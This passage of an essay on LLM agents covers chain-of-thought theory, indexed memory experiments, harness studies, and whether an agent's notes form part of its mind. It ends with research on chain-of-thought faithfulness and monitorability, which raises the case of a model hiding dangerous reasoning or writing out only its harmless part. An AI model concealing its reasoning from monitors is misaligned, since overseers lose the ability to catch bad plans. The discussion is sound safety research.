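TIME stands for the problems a Turing machine can solve in a given number of steps, and CoT for those a transformer can solve by writing that many tokens. There is also a limit on memory, since the imitation needs only about t(n) + log n space.

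| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About log n | Nothing that needs more than about log n of working memory |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, and everything a Turing machine can solve in about n steps |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A few written steps may add very little. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name any problem that a logarithmic number of steps, about ten for an input of 1,000 tokens, would help solve. However, about n² steps for an input of n tokens are enough to decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links.

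In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove that transformers keep gaining power as their chains of thought get longer. Transformers that write n^1.01 tokens can solve some problems that transformers writing n tokens cannot. The same holds for any larger starting budget t(n) of a reasonable kind and any increase in the exponent. Older theorems implied a gain only for a much larger increase, from t(n) to t(n)⁹. To prove the finer result, Le and colleagues suppose that a small increase adds nothing. By padding inputs with filler symbols, they show that the next small increase would then add nothing either, and repeating the argument eventually contradicts known results about Turing machines. Unlike the result about the cup game, this one does not depend on an unproved conjecture.

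All these theorems concern idealised transformers. The positive results assume that attention falls evenly on the best-matching tokens and ignores the rest, that each token's attention covers earlier tokens but not the token itself, and that each layer can normalise a chosen part of its input. They also let numerical precision grow slowly with the length of the text. The limits hold with or without the first three assumptions. More importantly, the positive results show that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may not produce them. The theorems also don't address whether the steps a trained model writes are the ones it actually uses.

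### Finding things in a large store

A long chain of thought only helps an agent while it is in the context window. Once the agent's notes outgrow that window, the agent has to find the right notes and load them, and how much work this takes depends on how the notes are organised.

In *The Library Theorem*, Mainen (2026) imagines a model that can read one page of a store at a time and knows nothing about a page before reading it. If the store has N pages in no particular order, finding an item takes (N + 1)/2 reads on average and N in the worst case. With an index, it takes at most log_b N (rounded up) + 1 reads, where b is the number of entries on an index page. Each entry points to a page or to a more detailed index, so each index read cuts the number of candidate pages by a factor of b.

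Databases have relied on this mathematics since the 1970s. Mainen applies it to notes that an agent writes for itself, where an index saves more reads as the store grows. Suppose an agent writes one page and looks up one earlier page at each step. Over 1,000 steps, it would need about 250,000 page reads without an index, but no more than 3,000 with an index that holds 50 entries per page.

To test the theorem, Mainen gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, a set of key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key. The keys were random four-digit numbers and the values were random four-letter strings. Mainen generated new pairs for each trial, so the answers could not be in the weights. The model could read the pairs only through tool calls, in pages of ten. 500 pairs filled 50 pages, so a search without an index should take about 25 page reads. The median over 50 trials was 21, a difference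 small enough to be due to chance. With an index, the median was 1, not counting the call that fetched the index.

Mainen also tried sorting the pages without providing an index, and shuffling the index so that its entries pointed to the wrong pages. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, repeated some of the conditions. These are the results for 500 items:

| Store | GPT-4o-mini: median reads | GPT-4o-mini: accuracy | GPT-5.4: median reads | GPT-5.4: accuracy |
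|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, no index | 21 | 94% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sorted, no index | 21 | 97% | 5 | 100% |
| Sorted, with index | 1 | 94% | 1 | 100% |
| Sorted, with shuffled index | 15.5 | 58% | Not tested | Not tested |

An agent can search sorted pages quickly even without an index. It can open the middle page, see which half must contain the key, and repeat, which takes about six reads for 50 pages. GPT-5.4 did this well. GPT-4o-mini started the same way but lost track of where it had looked, and did no better than when the pages were in random order.

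The result with the shuffled index is the best evidence that the agent used the index. All the answers were still in the store, but accuracy fell to 58%, far below the 94% the same model reached with no index. The agent also read fewer pages than it did without an index, so in many trials it probably gave up or guessed after following the index to the wrong place.

An index also greatly reduces token use, because each call resends the pages that the agent has already read. At 500 items, the median search used 25,005 tokens without an index and 1,832 with one. But 500 short pairs would easily fit in either model's context window, so a developer could have loaded them all. The results are more relevant to stores too big to load this way, and they cover only looking up one item by its exact key.

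An index only helps if the agent consults it. Mainen replaced the random strings with one-sentence encyclopedia facts, filed under words such as "abattoir" and "acetylene", and gave GPT-4o-mini a two-level index. Accuracy was 90% with 50 or 100 entries, but fell to 27% with 200 and was 43% with 500. With 200 entries, 22 of the 30 trials reached the 100,000-token limit. In the median trial, the agent didn't read any pages of entries and instead produced plausible answers from its weights.

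The trouble came from familiar content combined with a longer procedure. Mainen blames the familiar content, since the same two-level index gave 90% accuracy on 500 random pairs and 100% on a list of plain numbers. But the longer procedure also contributed, because the same model scored 100% on 200 encyclopedia entries and 90% on 500 with a simple one-level index. Mainen didn't report whether GPT-5.4 makes the same mistake.

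The practical advice Mainen draws from this is sensible either way. Language models should build indexes, because deciding where an item belongs requires understanding it, but ordinary software should follow those indexes. Mainen also takes the theorem as support for extended cognition, although embedded cognition predicts the same savings.

### Exact and current answers

Some answers are hard to get from the weights, however well an agent organises its notes. Trott's example is exact arithmetic. An agent also has to look up anything that has changed since training, such as today's exchange rate.

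Several 2026 results from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields, show how the same model does with and without such help. The scores for Claude Mythos Preview come from an online summary of Anthropic's report on that model, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. The AI software company Vellum has collected Anthropic's figures for the other three models.

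| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

Mythos Preview answered nearly 200 more exam questions correctly with tools, which included web search and code execution. But the harness also compacted its context every 50,000 tokens and let it continue for up to 3 million, so some of the improvement may come from having more tokens to work with. Web search could also turn up leaked answers, because people discuss the exam online. Anthropic blocked known sources of these answers, had another model check the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if Mythos Preview had found it in such a source.

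Fable 5.1 scored highest without tools and gained least from them. It had fewer missed marks to recover, but it also recovered a smaller share of them with tools, about 10% compared with 16% for Opus 5. Four models from one company are too few to establish a trend. Up-to-date information also does little to raise scores on an exam with fixed answers, though finding it is one of the main reasons to search the web.

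### How outside resources change the task

Zhou and colleagues base their account of these gains on the work of Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who studied what he called cognitive artifacts, things people make to store, display or work on information. Norman's main idea was that they help by changing the task. With a shopping list, a shopper only has to recognise each item as she reads, which is easier than recalling it, even though her memory has not improved. A map similarly lets a traveller see spatial relations that she would otherwise have to work out.

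According to Zhou and colleagues, an agent's memory store works like the shopping list, turning recall into recognition. The model at the web shop could read the note and recognise what to do, without having to recall the failing test. Choosing what to retrieve therefore matters more than storing a lot, because a large store that returns the wrong notes still leaves the model relying on recall.

Skills let an agent follow a written procedure instead of improvising one. A model that can release a new version of a program may still skip a step or do the job differently each time. A skill file sets out the steps, rules of thumb for choosing between options, and the conditions the result must meet. The model then has to pick the right file and follow it, and it can combine several files for a bigger job. To save space in the context, a harness can show only each skill's name and a short description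 until the model opens the file.

Protocols replace improvised messages with structured ones. Without a protocol, the shop's agent could word a refund request in its own way, but the payment service might misinterpret it. With one, the agent fills in fields for the order number, amount and currency, and the software can reject a request with a missing field. A protocol can also specify who may approve the refund and what happens if the payment fails.

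This is mostly a way of interpreting existing systems, and Zhou and colleagues describe their discussion of skills as theoretical. But Mainen's experiment with sorted pages fits it well. The index replaced a task GPT-4o-mini did badly, planning a search through the pages, with one it did well, picking the right line from a list.

The review also describes drawbacks. Looking things up and calling tools takes time, and everything an agent loads takes up context it could have used for the problem. If skill files overlap or go into too much detail, a model may follow the instructions closely but neglect the goal. Having too many tools makes it hard to choose one. Past a certain point, the model puts more effort into managing its files and tools than into the task. Files and tools also give attackers more ways to interfere. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend keeping general abilities such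 as language and common sense in the weights, and moving out what changes quickly, what many agents need to share, or what people need to inspect.

### When more scaffolding stops helping

Engineers often call the harness and its aids *scaffolding*, which suggests they are temporary. Zhou and colleagues expect better models to make parts of it unnecessary. For example, a model that always formats its output correctly needs less software to check the format. Training could also teach a model better search strategies or more reliable procedures. But training cannot supply facts from after the training date, and a transformer with more layers would still be limited in what it can do in one pass.

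Anthropic gives an example of a model needing less scaffolding than its predecessors. The company's earlier models struggled to play the video game Pokémon FireRed even with extra tools, but Claude Fable 5 finished it with a minimal harness that only let it see the screen.

Weaker models can become much more accurate with external scaffolds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), other AI models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, raising its average accuracy on four benchmarks from 0.488 to 0.763. All 57 runs beat the unaided model, and with the best scaffold it outperformed the larger GPT-5.4, which had no scaffold, on every benchmark. The scaffolds helped most where their builders could turn the necessary reasoning into fixed code, so part of the gain came from reasoning the builders had already done.

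In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison between weak and strong models. They ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models with two harnesses: mini-SWE-agent, which offers little more than a command line, and OpenCode, a full product with many more features. On a sample of 300 software bugs, OpenCode outscored mini-SWE-agent by 6 percentage points with the weakest Qwen model and by 2.67 with the strongest. With the DeepSeek models, OpenCode did little for the weakest, helped those in the middle more, and led by only 34.3% to 33.7% with the strongest.

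These differences are small. Six points is 18 bugs out of 300, 2.67 points is 8, and the strongest DeepSeek model solved two more bugs with OpenCode. However, Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in public results on another set of bugs, where a harness called OpenHands raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 13.6 points and that of its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, by only 5.47.

The pattern reversed when the task was to build a whole program. In ProgramBench, an agent can run an existing program but has to write its own code to reproduce the program's behaviour. Only the latest models consistently did better with OpenCode. The strongest Qwen model gained 8.8 points, compared with 2.67 on bug repair. Hu and colleagues suggest that repairing a bug usually follows a familiar routine and involves only a few files, and that developers may have trained their models specifically for it. Building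 a program takes more organising, and a model has to be fairly capable to use a complicated harness for that. Whether a stronger model needs less scaffolding therefore depends on the task.

A good model also doesn't necessarily make up for a bad harness. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compares five harnesses on much smaller models, with 0.75 to 4.7 billion weights. The choice of harness mattered at every size. When a model began repeating itself, one useful check interrupted it and cleared its context, after which the same model could finish the task.

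Hu and colleagues added features one at a time to the simple harness and ran two strong models on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. Dedicated tools for reading and editing files raised the scores by 4.57 points for the Qwen model and 3.54 for the DeepSeek model. Subagents, which are separate runs of the model that each take on part of the job, helped more when their roles suited the task, adding 5.91 and 4.46 points. Subagents with general roles such as "architecture design" lowered the scores.

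Compressing the context also lowered the models' scores, by 4.86 and 3.85 points, probably because the shortened history left out requirements and details they needed later. It did cut the text sent to them by 54% and 77%. A harness with all the features still did better than one with any single feature, gaining 7.37 and 6.21 points over the simple version.

The full-featured harness also changed how agents explored. Running the original program to see how it behaves is an epistemic action, and the agents could do it too much or too little. When one agent had to reproduce jq, a data-processing tool, it ran the original 133 times under the simple harness, and its own version passed 25% of the tests. Under the full-featured harness, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. For calcurse, a calendar program, the simple harness led to only 3 runs and a score of 62%, while the full-featured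 harness led to 45 runs and 75%.

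## Do an agent's notes and tools count as part of its cognitive system?

An agent's performance depends on its notes and tools, but calling them part of its thinking requires a further reason to draw the boundary of its cognitive system around them. That boundary could be drawn in at least five places.

### Five possible boundaries

The narrowest boundary includes only the weights, since nothing else in the system could write a sentence without them. But the weights do nothing until somebody calls the model, as Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Text to Life*. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) summarise three further objections from David Chalmers, who invented Otto with Clark. First, a model in this sense is an abstract function that no computer need ever run. Second, it doesn't change during a conversation. Third, when computers do run it, its behaviour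 varies so much between conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it.

A wider boundary also includes the context because, as Nisioti and colleagues put it, the model's internal state at any moment is entirely a function of what the context window contains. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation. The hardware is a poor candidate for what they are talking to, because one conversation can pass through several data centres and one processor can serve many conversations at once.

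The next candidate is the memory store. Its files sit outside the model, so the reason for counting them as part of the cognitive system has to be what they do. Mainen argues that a model with indexed files is a different cognitive system from the model alone, because the files do the job of a larger context window. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a 2025 survey, classifies the same parts by purpose. It uses "LLM memory" for methods that rewrite or extend a model's internal state, and "agent memory" for an external base that a decision-making agent keeps adding to. This classification is useful for sorting software, but it doesn't settle whether either kind of memory is part of a mind.

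Someone could go further and include the tools and the harness. If the web shop's model had worked out the test results itself, most people would have called that reasoning, so the parity principle seems to cover the test program that produced them instead. Some abilities also appear only when the model is combined with its tools and harness. Van Duijn and colleagues mention Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which models failed to coordinate until developers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. They also point out that if an agent keeps a map of its surroundings in a file, the map belongs to the system rather than the model.

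The widest boundary encloses the whole deployment, including users and other agents. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend something close to this. They compare a chatbot conversation with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Knowing what the queen and the bard want helps an onlooker predict the game. They still deny that these characters have minds, because the minds of the two players explain the game more simply. They think the character a chatbot plays has no equally good alternative explanation, since nobody could predict the conversation from the model's computations. They conclude that this character plausibly has a mind, which belongs to the conversation between user and model.

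This argument relies on a standard from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which Keeling and Street adopt without defending. Under that standard, a thing has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it is an efficient way to predict what it does. The argument also supports a boundary around the conversation, which is smaller than the deployment. A deployment includes billing software, so anyone who counts the deployment as the cognitive system needs a reason to exclude that software.

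### Text that is both output and input

The chain of thought, which the model both writes and reads, is the hardest item to classify. Attention carries information from one step to the next. For each token in the context, each attention layer computes a *key*, which marks what kind of information is there, and a *value*, which holds the information. The software keeps both in a cache. When the model processes a later token, it compares a query with the stored keys and draws in the values whose keys match. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than today's best, the pass at token 101 draws on 64,000 of these links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers.

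The written words are therefore only part of what the model carries forward. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A pattern of activity representing "rabbit" had appeared before Claude wrote the first word of that line, though someone who had read only "His hunger" could not have known how the line would end.

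Beckmann and Butlin use this example against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who holds that a written record is the only thing connecting the steps of a conversation, and that the lasting companion people seem to meet there is an illusion. They are right that the cache holds a great deal that isn't in the text, but the same weights can rebuild the cache from the same text. Providers usually do this when a conversation moves to another server, because it takes fewer resources than moving the cache, and the rebuilt version is almost identical. So the state is determined by the text and the weights together. A different model, given the words "His hunger", would form its own plan and might end the line with "habit".

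Writing a token also settles something that the forward pass left open. The pass gives a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one, and later passes can build on that choice. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes the chain of thought as hidden computation turned into a public series of tokens that the model can reuse. The chain of thought can do more than report a finished thought, although a later pass may ignore it.

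This is a good reason to count the chain of thought as part of the agent's cognitive system, along with the weights and context, for as long as the model that wrote it is still working from it. Once the model copies a sentence into NOTES.md, any other model or person can read that sentence or alter it before the model sees it again, so it resembles an entry in Otto's notebook.

### Applying the notebook conditions

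Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he used it constantly, could easily access it, automatically endorsed what he found there, and had consciously endorsed it in the past. In *The World as Memory*, a short essay on agent design, Upadhyaya claims that a code repository meets the same standard for a coding agent. The repository is certainly available, but the agent probably doesn't endorse its contents automatically. The agent at the web shop opened the pricing file because it suspected a mistake there, and it ran the tests because it didn't trust the code without them. People had also written most of that code before the agent saw it. A notes file that the agent wrote itself is a better candidate.

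Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, make the most detailed attempt to apply the conditions to agents. They interpret constancy and easy access as a latency budget, a limit on how long an agent may wait for its memory. An agent works in steps, each a single call to the model. If a lookup takes very little time compared with a step, the agent can do one at every step, and the store is always available, as Otto's notebook is. If lookups take too long, the agent has to ration them.

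They express this as a formula for the number of lookups an agent can afford per step:

f_max = β/(1 − β) × r/c

Here β is the share of total time that memory may use, r is the time the model takes to reason through one step, and c is the time one lookup takes. Suppose β is 10% and r is one second. If the store runs inside the agent's own process and a small local program encodes the query, a lookup takes about 117 microseconds, so the agent can make 1/9 × 1/0.0001166, or about 953, lookups per step. If the store and the encoding service are both across a network, a lookup takes about 312 milliseconds, so the agent can make about 0.36 lookups per step, or roughly one every three steps.

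Khan and Lipizzi tested whether lookup speed affects results by giving two small GPT-5 models a stream of 24 security alerts, half of them reworded duplicates of earlier ones. The models could see only their last four exchanges, so they lost access to much of what they had already investigated. Before each new investigation, a piece of code called a loop guard searched a store of past actions and blocked any repeat. The guard could spend 100 milliseconds per turn of six alerts. Khan and Lipizzi then added a delay to every lookup and changed nothing else.

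| Added delay per lookup | Lookups the budget allowed | Repeated investigations, of 12 (GPT-5-nano) | Repeated investigations, of 12 (GPT-5-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 ms | 19 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 15 ms | 17 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 30 ms | 8–9 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 50 ms | 4 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

These are averages over five runs. The slow store never gave a wrong answer, but a single lookup took 110 milliseconds, which exceeded the time budget. The guard therefore never ran, and the models repeated every investigation they didn't recognize as a duplicate themselves. The agent clearly depended on the store, but it is less clear that the store needs to be so fast. When Khan and Lipizzi dropped the guard and loaded the store's contents into the context once at the start of each turn, as many commercial systems do, the models repeated only 0.6 and 0.4 investigations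 on average.

Oddly, the latency reading also lets a designer's choice affect what counts as working memory. Khan and Lipizzi say that a store is eligible to be part of an agent's working memory if it is fast enough to cross a threshold, but the designer chooses β. Raising β from 10% to 20% more than doubles the number of lookups that fit the budget, which could bring a store across the threshold without any change to the store or the model. Khan and Lipizzi reply that the ranking of stores stays the same at any budget, which is true, but a ranking doesn't determine where the mind stops. They accept that the threshold depends on the thinker's own pace, so a store too slow for one agent could be working memory for a slower one. By the same measure, Otto's notebook is too slow to be working memory. They class it as long-term memory, which fits Clark and Chalmers's description.

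### Writing often and reading once

Speed is not enough, and a second experiment shows why. A user planning a trip mentioned five constraints, such as being vegetarian, and several messages later asked the agent to list them. The agent could see only the last four messages. Without a memory store, all four GPT-5 models recalled 0 of 5 in every run, even when Khan and Lipizzi warned them that earlier messages would disappear. With a store and tools for saving and recalling, they averaged between 3.6 and 4.8. (Agents that had no store, but had to repeat all the constraints at the end of every reply, scored a perfect 5, though over longer conversations this costs more.)

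The store kept everything the agents wrote to it during the conversation, which came to between 7 and 17 items. The agents read from it only once, when the user asked, and that lookup returned at most eight items. Because the agents couldn't see what they had already saved, they saved some constraints several times in different words, and the copies crowded out other constraints in the results. When Khan and Lipizzi added a check that silently discarded near-duplicates, the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0.

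Khan and Lipizzi acknowledge that their agents' use of this store failed Clark and Chalmers's endorsement condition, and they don't claim that the store was part of the agents' working memory, even though it returned results in about 100 microseconds. Their diagnosis is slightly off. In all twenty runs with the original store, the agent's reply contained every constraint that the lookup had returned, so the agents accepted what they found but failed to look. That failure bears on the first condition, which, as Khan and Lipizzi themselves note, includes the requirement that Otto rarely act without consulting his notebook where it would be relevant. Mainen reached a similar conclusion about agents that ignored an index and answered from their weights. He considers such an agent a closed system, which a store extends only if the agent consults it and treats it as authoritative.

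Khan and Lipizzi think the loop guard satisfies the endorsement condition, because its code checks the store before every investigation and acts on the result. But the model only proposes an investigation, and the harness looks up the record and blocks the repeat. If the agent includes the harness, then the agent endorses what is in the store. If the agent is only the model and its context, the harness is an outside system correcting it. The condition can't settle where the agent's boundary lies here, because applying it requires already having drawn one.

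The remaining condition, past conscious endorsement, is hard to apply to a system that may not be conscious. A weaker version would require only that the agent stored the information because it had judged it to be true. The agent's own notes often meet this requirement, but skill files written by a developer and most of the code in a repository don't. Khan and Lipizzi leave the endorsement condition aside, since Clark and Chalmers were unsure of it themselves.

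### Where an agent is unlike Otto

Otto had a mind before he had a notebook, and he still wants to see an exhibition when the notebook is shut. An agent has nothing comparable between calls. Overnight at the web shop, only the files and the model's weights remained, and the weights had never changed. The notes could therefore be considered more central to the agent than the notebook is to Otto, since only they recorded how far the repair had got, or one could conclude that there was no continuing mind for them to belong to. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) gives some support to the second reading. It describes memory as a way to simulate the retention of state, and warns that the same question with the same memory can produce answers too inconsistent to come from a single unified agent.

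A developer can also give one model's memory to another. If Inga picked up Otto's notebook, she wouldn't acquire his beliefs, because she has no habit of relying on it. But a new model that opens NOTES.md with instructions to trust it has the same relationship to the file as the old model had. Philosophers disagree about a similar case, in which a provider switches models during a conversation. For Chalmers, the conversation continues as a single thread. Beckmann and Butlin think it contains two minds in succession, because the new model has to discard the old keys and values and compute its own from the transcript. Keeling and Street hold that one character can persist through the change, since it never belonged to a particular model. The break is larger with a notes file, because the new model doesn't receive the full transcript, only what the old one wrote down.

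Agents can also share notes, which makes it harder to count the notes as part of any one agent's mind. Suppose ten copies of a model work on the shop's code and use the same file of notes. If the file is part of each agent's mind, the ten minds overlap, and when one copy writes that the tax module is fine, the other nine acquire that belief before reading it. It is simpler to say that the ten agents share a noticeboard. One could also treat the copies and their file as a single system, as Hutchins did with a ship's navigation team, but then the file is part of the team's cognitive system and not any one agent's.

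The objection from derived content also works differently for language models. Adams and Aizawa wanted to exclude Otto's notebook because its words mean something only by convention. A language model learns largely from conventional text, so it is not obvious that its internal states have any meaning of their own. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, survey the main philosophical theories of representation, including the theory that a state represents whatever it carries information about, and argue that the internal states of language models satisfy them. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that what models write has no meaning, because words have meaning only if the speaker has the right kind of intentions, which language models can't plausibly have.

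If Goldstein and Levinstein are right, the objection counts against an agent's notes about as much as against Otto's. But if the model's inner states have no content of their own, the model fails the test too, and the objection gives no reason to draw the boundary between the model and its notes.

### Wilson and Rupert on agents

*Six views of embodied cognition* (Wilson, 2002) argues for studying the mind alone mainly because it lasts, whereas systems that include the surroundings form and break up continually. By this test, the harness unexpectedly has a stronger claim to be part of an agent's cognitive system than the conversation, where the model does its reasoning. The combination of one model and one context breaks up when the session ends, but a notes file such as NOTES.md remains, and the harness runs the model in the same loop for every job.

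A defender of the narrower boundary could answer that the context window counts because it is a permanent part of the system and only its contents change, just as a person's working memory persists while thoughts come and go. That is reasonable, but by the same reasoning a memory folder that the agent checks at the start of every session counts too.

Rupert makes the idea more precise. In his view, the "relatively durable cognitive system" marks the most plausible line between what is cognitive and what is not, as quoted in a review of his 2009 book, *Cognitive Systems and the Extended Mind*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Roughly, the parts of such a system tend to work together across many different tasks, a criterion that Rupert (2019), in *What Is a Cognitive System?*, calls the conditional probability of co-contribution. An agent's weights, its context and the loop that the harness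 runs contribute to everything it does. A currency converter contributes now and then, and the notes on the shop's rounding error contribute to one job. Rupert uses durability to argue that human cognition stays inside the organism. Applied to an agent, the same criterion puts part of the harness inside the system and leaves most tools outside.

*Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* contrasts human memory, which suffers from interference, with a notebook, which doesn't. Language models show a similar contrast. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the *reversal curse*, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". For example, it may be able to name a celebrity's parent but not the celebrity when given the parent. But models easily reverse facts that are in the context window. So knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the context behave differently, and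 a psychologist of language models would want to distinguish them. Yet few people would exclude the context from the agent's cognitive system for that reason, which suggests that a difference in behaviour isn't enough to exclude the agent's notes either.

His telephone directory example is more damaging, at least to the idea that speed makes a store eligible. An agent could hold an encyclopedia in its own process, and the harness could search it at every step and pass on whatever it found. On the three conditions that Khan and Lipizzi use, the agent would believe everything in the encyclopedia, including articles it had never retrieved. Saying that the agent has a fast encyclopedia describes the arrangement just as well, without implying that it believes all of the contents.

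### Does an auditor need to settle this?

Engineers mostly don't need to settle whether an agent's notes and tools are part of its cognitive system. Zhou and colleagues judge an external component by whether it makes the agent more reliable and easier to govern. Khan and Lipizzi concede to Adams and Aizawa that measuring how closely two things are coupled cannot prove that one is part of the other. They address their own claim only to people who already call the context window "working memory" because of its function, and add that anyone who rejects the claim "loses nothing that is measured".

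An auditor could take the same attitude. Someone who certifies diving equipment inspects the air tank because the diver will drown if it fails, whether or not the tank counts as part of the diver's body. If a false note led the shop's agent to skip the tax module, the auditor needs to find the note and show that the agent would have acted differently without it. People on both sides of the philosophical argument would investigate this causal question in the same way.

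One reason to care about the answer is that it changes what people think they are testing. If Mainen is right that a model with a store is a different cognitive system, then a company that tests its model with an empty memory folder has tested something other than the agent its customers use. If the store is only a resource, the company has tested the right agent in unusual conditions. This can affect whether the company retests, because people tend to repeat an evaluation when the thing itself changes but overlook changes in its surroundings. But the company could avoid the problem by retesting whenever anything that strongly affects the agent's behaviour changes. Because this rule requires only a causal influence on behaviour, it would also cover a website the agent relies on, which hardly anyone would call part of its mind.

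The views also differ over what an agent believes. Suppose the notes record a failing test, and a customer later asks whether the agent knew about the failure overnight, when no session was running. If the notes are part of the agent, it knew. Otherwise the information was only on a disk, and the agent would have learned it again in the morning. A court or an insurer might care about the difference, though either could make a rule about which records count as known, as organisations already do with files that no employee remembers.

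The constitutive view adds the most when someone edits an agent's notes. When the shop's owner deletes a line from NOTES.md, she is either tidying a file or altering the agent. For most purposes, she can just log the edit and see what the agent does next. The distinction would matter more if agents had interests of their own, because altering someone's memory is more serious than correcting a document. Beckmann and Butlin give AI welfare as one reason to ask where the mind is, and we can't tell from an account of causes alone whom an edit would harm. If the ten copies share the file, the deletion would alter all ten agents on the constitutive view, including any that never open the file again. An auditor tracing an error would still start with the log of which copies read the line before the owner deleted it.

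## Does an agent's written reasoning do the work or only describe it?

While repairing the web shop's code, the model wrote in its chain of thought that the code rounds each price before adding the prices up, and then it moved the rounding. Anyone checking the repair would take that sentence as the reason for the edit. The model may have needed to write that step, in which case a different sentence would have led to a different edit. Or it may have settled on the edit as soon as it read the pricing file, and written the sentence only because explanations usually come before edits.

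An agent's written reasoning may be part of the computation that produces an edit, or it may only accompany an edit the model would have made anyway. In the second case the reasoning can still be accurate, but changing it would not change the edit. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats these roles as two routes from prompt to answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. A model can use both routes at once.

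Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems show what written steps make possible, but researchers have to run experiments to find out what role those steps play in a trained model.

### Needing to write and tending to write

A model may write out its reasoning because it can't do the task otherwise, or simply out of habit. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls these the necessity and the propensity to think out loud.

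Only a limited number of dependent steps fit into one forward pass. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only if the model writes a token and then reads it, so a longer series of steps has to pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory. Korbak and colleagues add that current models by default use this text much as people use language, so people can generally understand it.

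If a dangerous plan takes more reasoning than a model can do without writing, some of that reasoning must appear in the text. A mere propensity to write out reasoning gives weaker assurance. It may reveal bad behaviour that nobody would otherwise notice, but the model could stop writing and behave just as badly. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even necessity has limits, because the text might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, and some dangerous actions may need hardly any reasoning.

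### Interfering with the text

The practice of having models write down intermediate results goes back to *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021), which trained transformers to use a scratchpad and found that they became much better at long addition and at working through computer programs. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model was using such text by interfering with it in four ways and observing the effect on the answers. They gave their main model, which had 175 billion weights, eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

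In one question, 30% of the people in an imaginary country own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The task is to find what percentage of the whole population owns at least four. The model wrote out the multiplication and chose 7.2%.

The simplest way to interfere with the written reasoning is to delete everything after a given sentence and make the model answer at once. If the answer changes, the model was using the deleted part. If it stays the same, the deleted part wasn't needed, though it may still correctly describe a calculation the model did within a forward pass.

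Another test inserts an error into the model's written reasoning and lets the model continue. When Lanham and colleagues changed the 24% to 20%, the model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so it was clearly using the written text. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the error may have had no effect or the model may have corrected it.

The results varied greatly between sets of questions. The last two columns of this table show roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over all the places where Lanham and colleagues cut the text or inserted an error.

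| Questions | Accuracy without written reasoning | Accuracy with it | Answers changed by cutting | Answers changed by an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model hardly used its written reasoning on easy science questions, but relied on it a good deal on the logic problems and gained almost nothing. A model can therefore rely on its reasoning without benefiting much from it. Smaller models often relied on theirs more. A model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the large model did on seven of the eight question sets, probably because it could do less without writing out its reasoning.

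The error test is much harder to interpret for newer reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted false facts, wrong steps, random characters and Wikipedia paragraphs into the reasoning of nine such models. They used only problems that the models had already solved, and the models nearly always still reached the right answer. The models often wrote something like "Wait, no" and then corrected the reasoning. These corrections show that the models processed the text closely enough to find the mistake, whereas the 2023 interpretation would take an unchanged answer as a sign that they ignored it.

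Probing a model's activations complements the cutting test and doesn't require deleting anything. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict a model's eventual answer from its activations while it was still writing. On easy questions that mostly require recall, the probes could identify the answer long before a monitor reading the text could. Stopping the model once the probe's confidence was high saved up to 80% of the tokens on those questions, with similar accuracy, but only up to 30% on a set of hard science questions. The same model can therefore work out some answers in its written reasoning and merely describe others it has already reached.

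### Rewording and rows of dots

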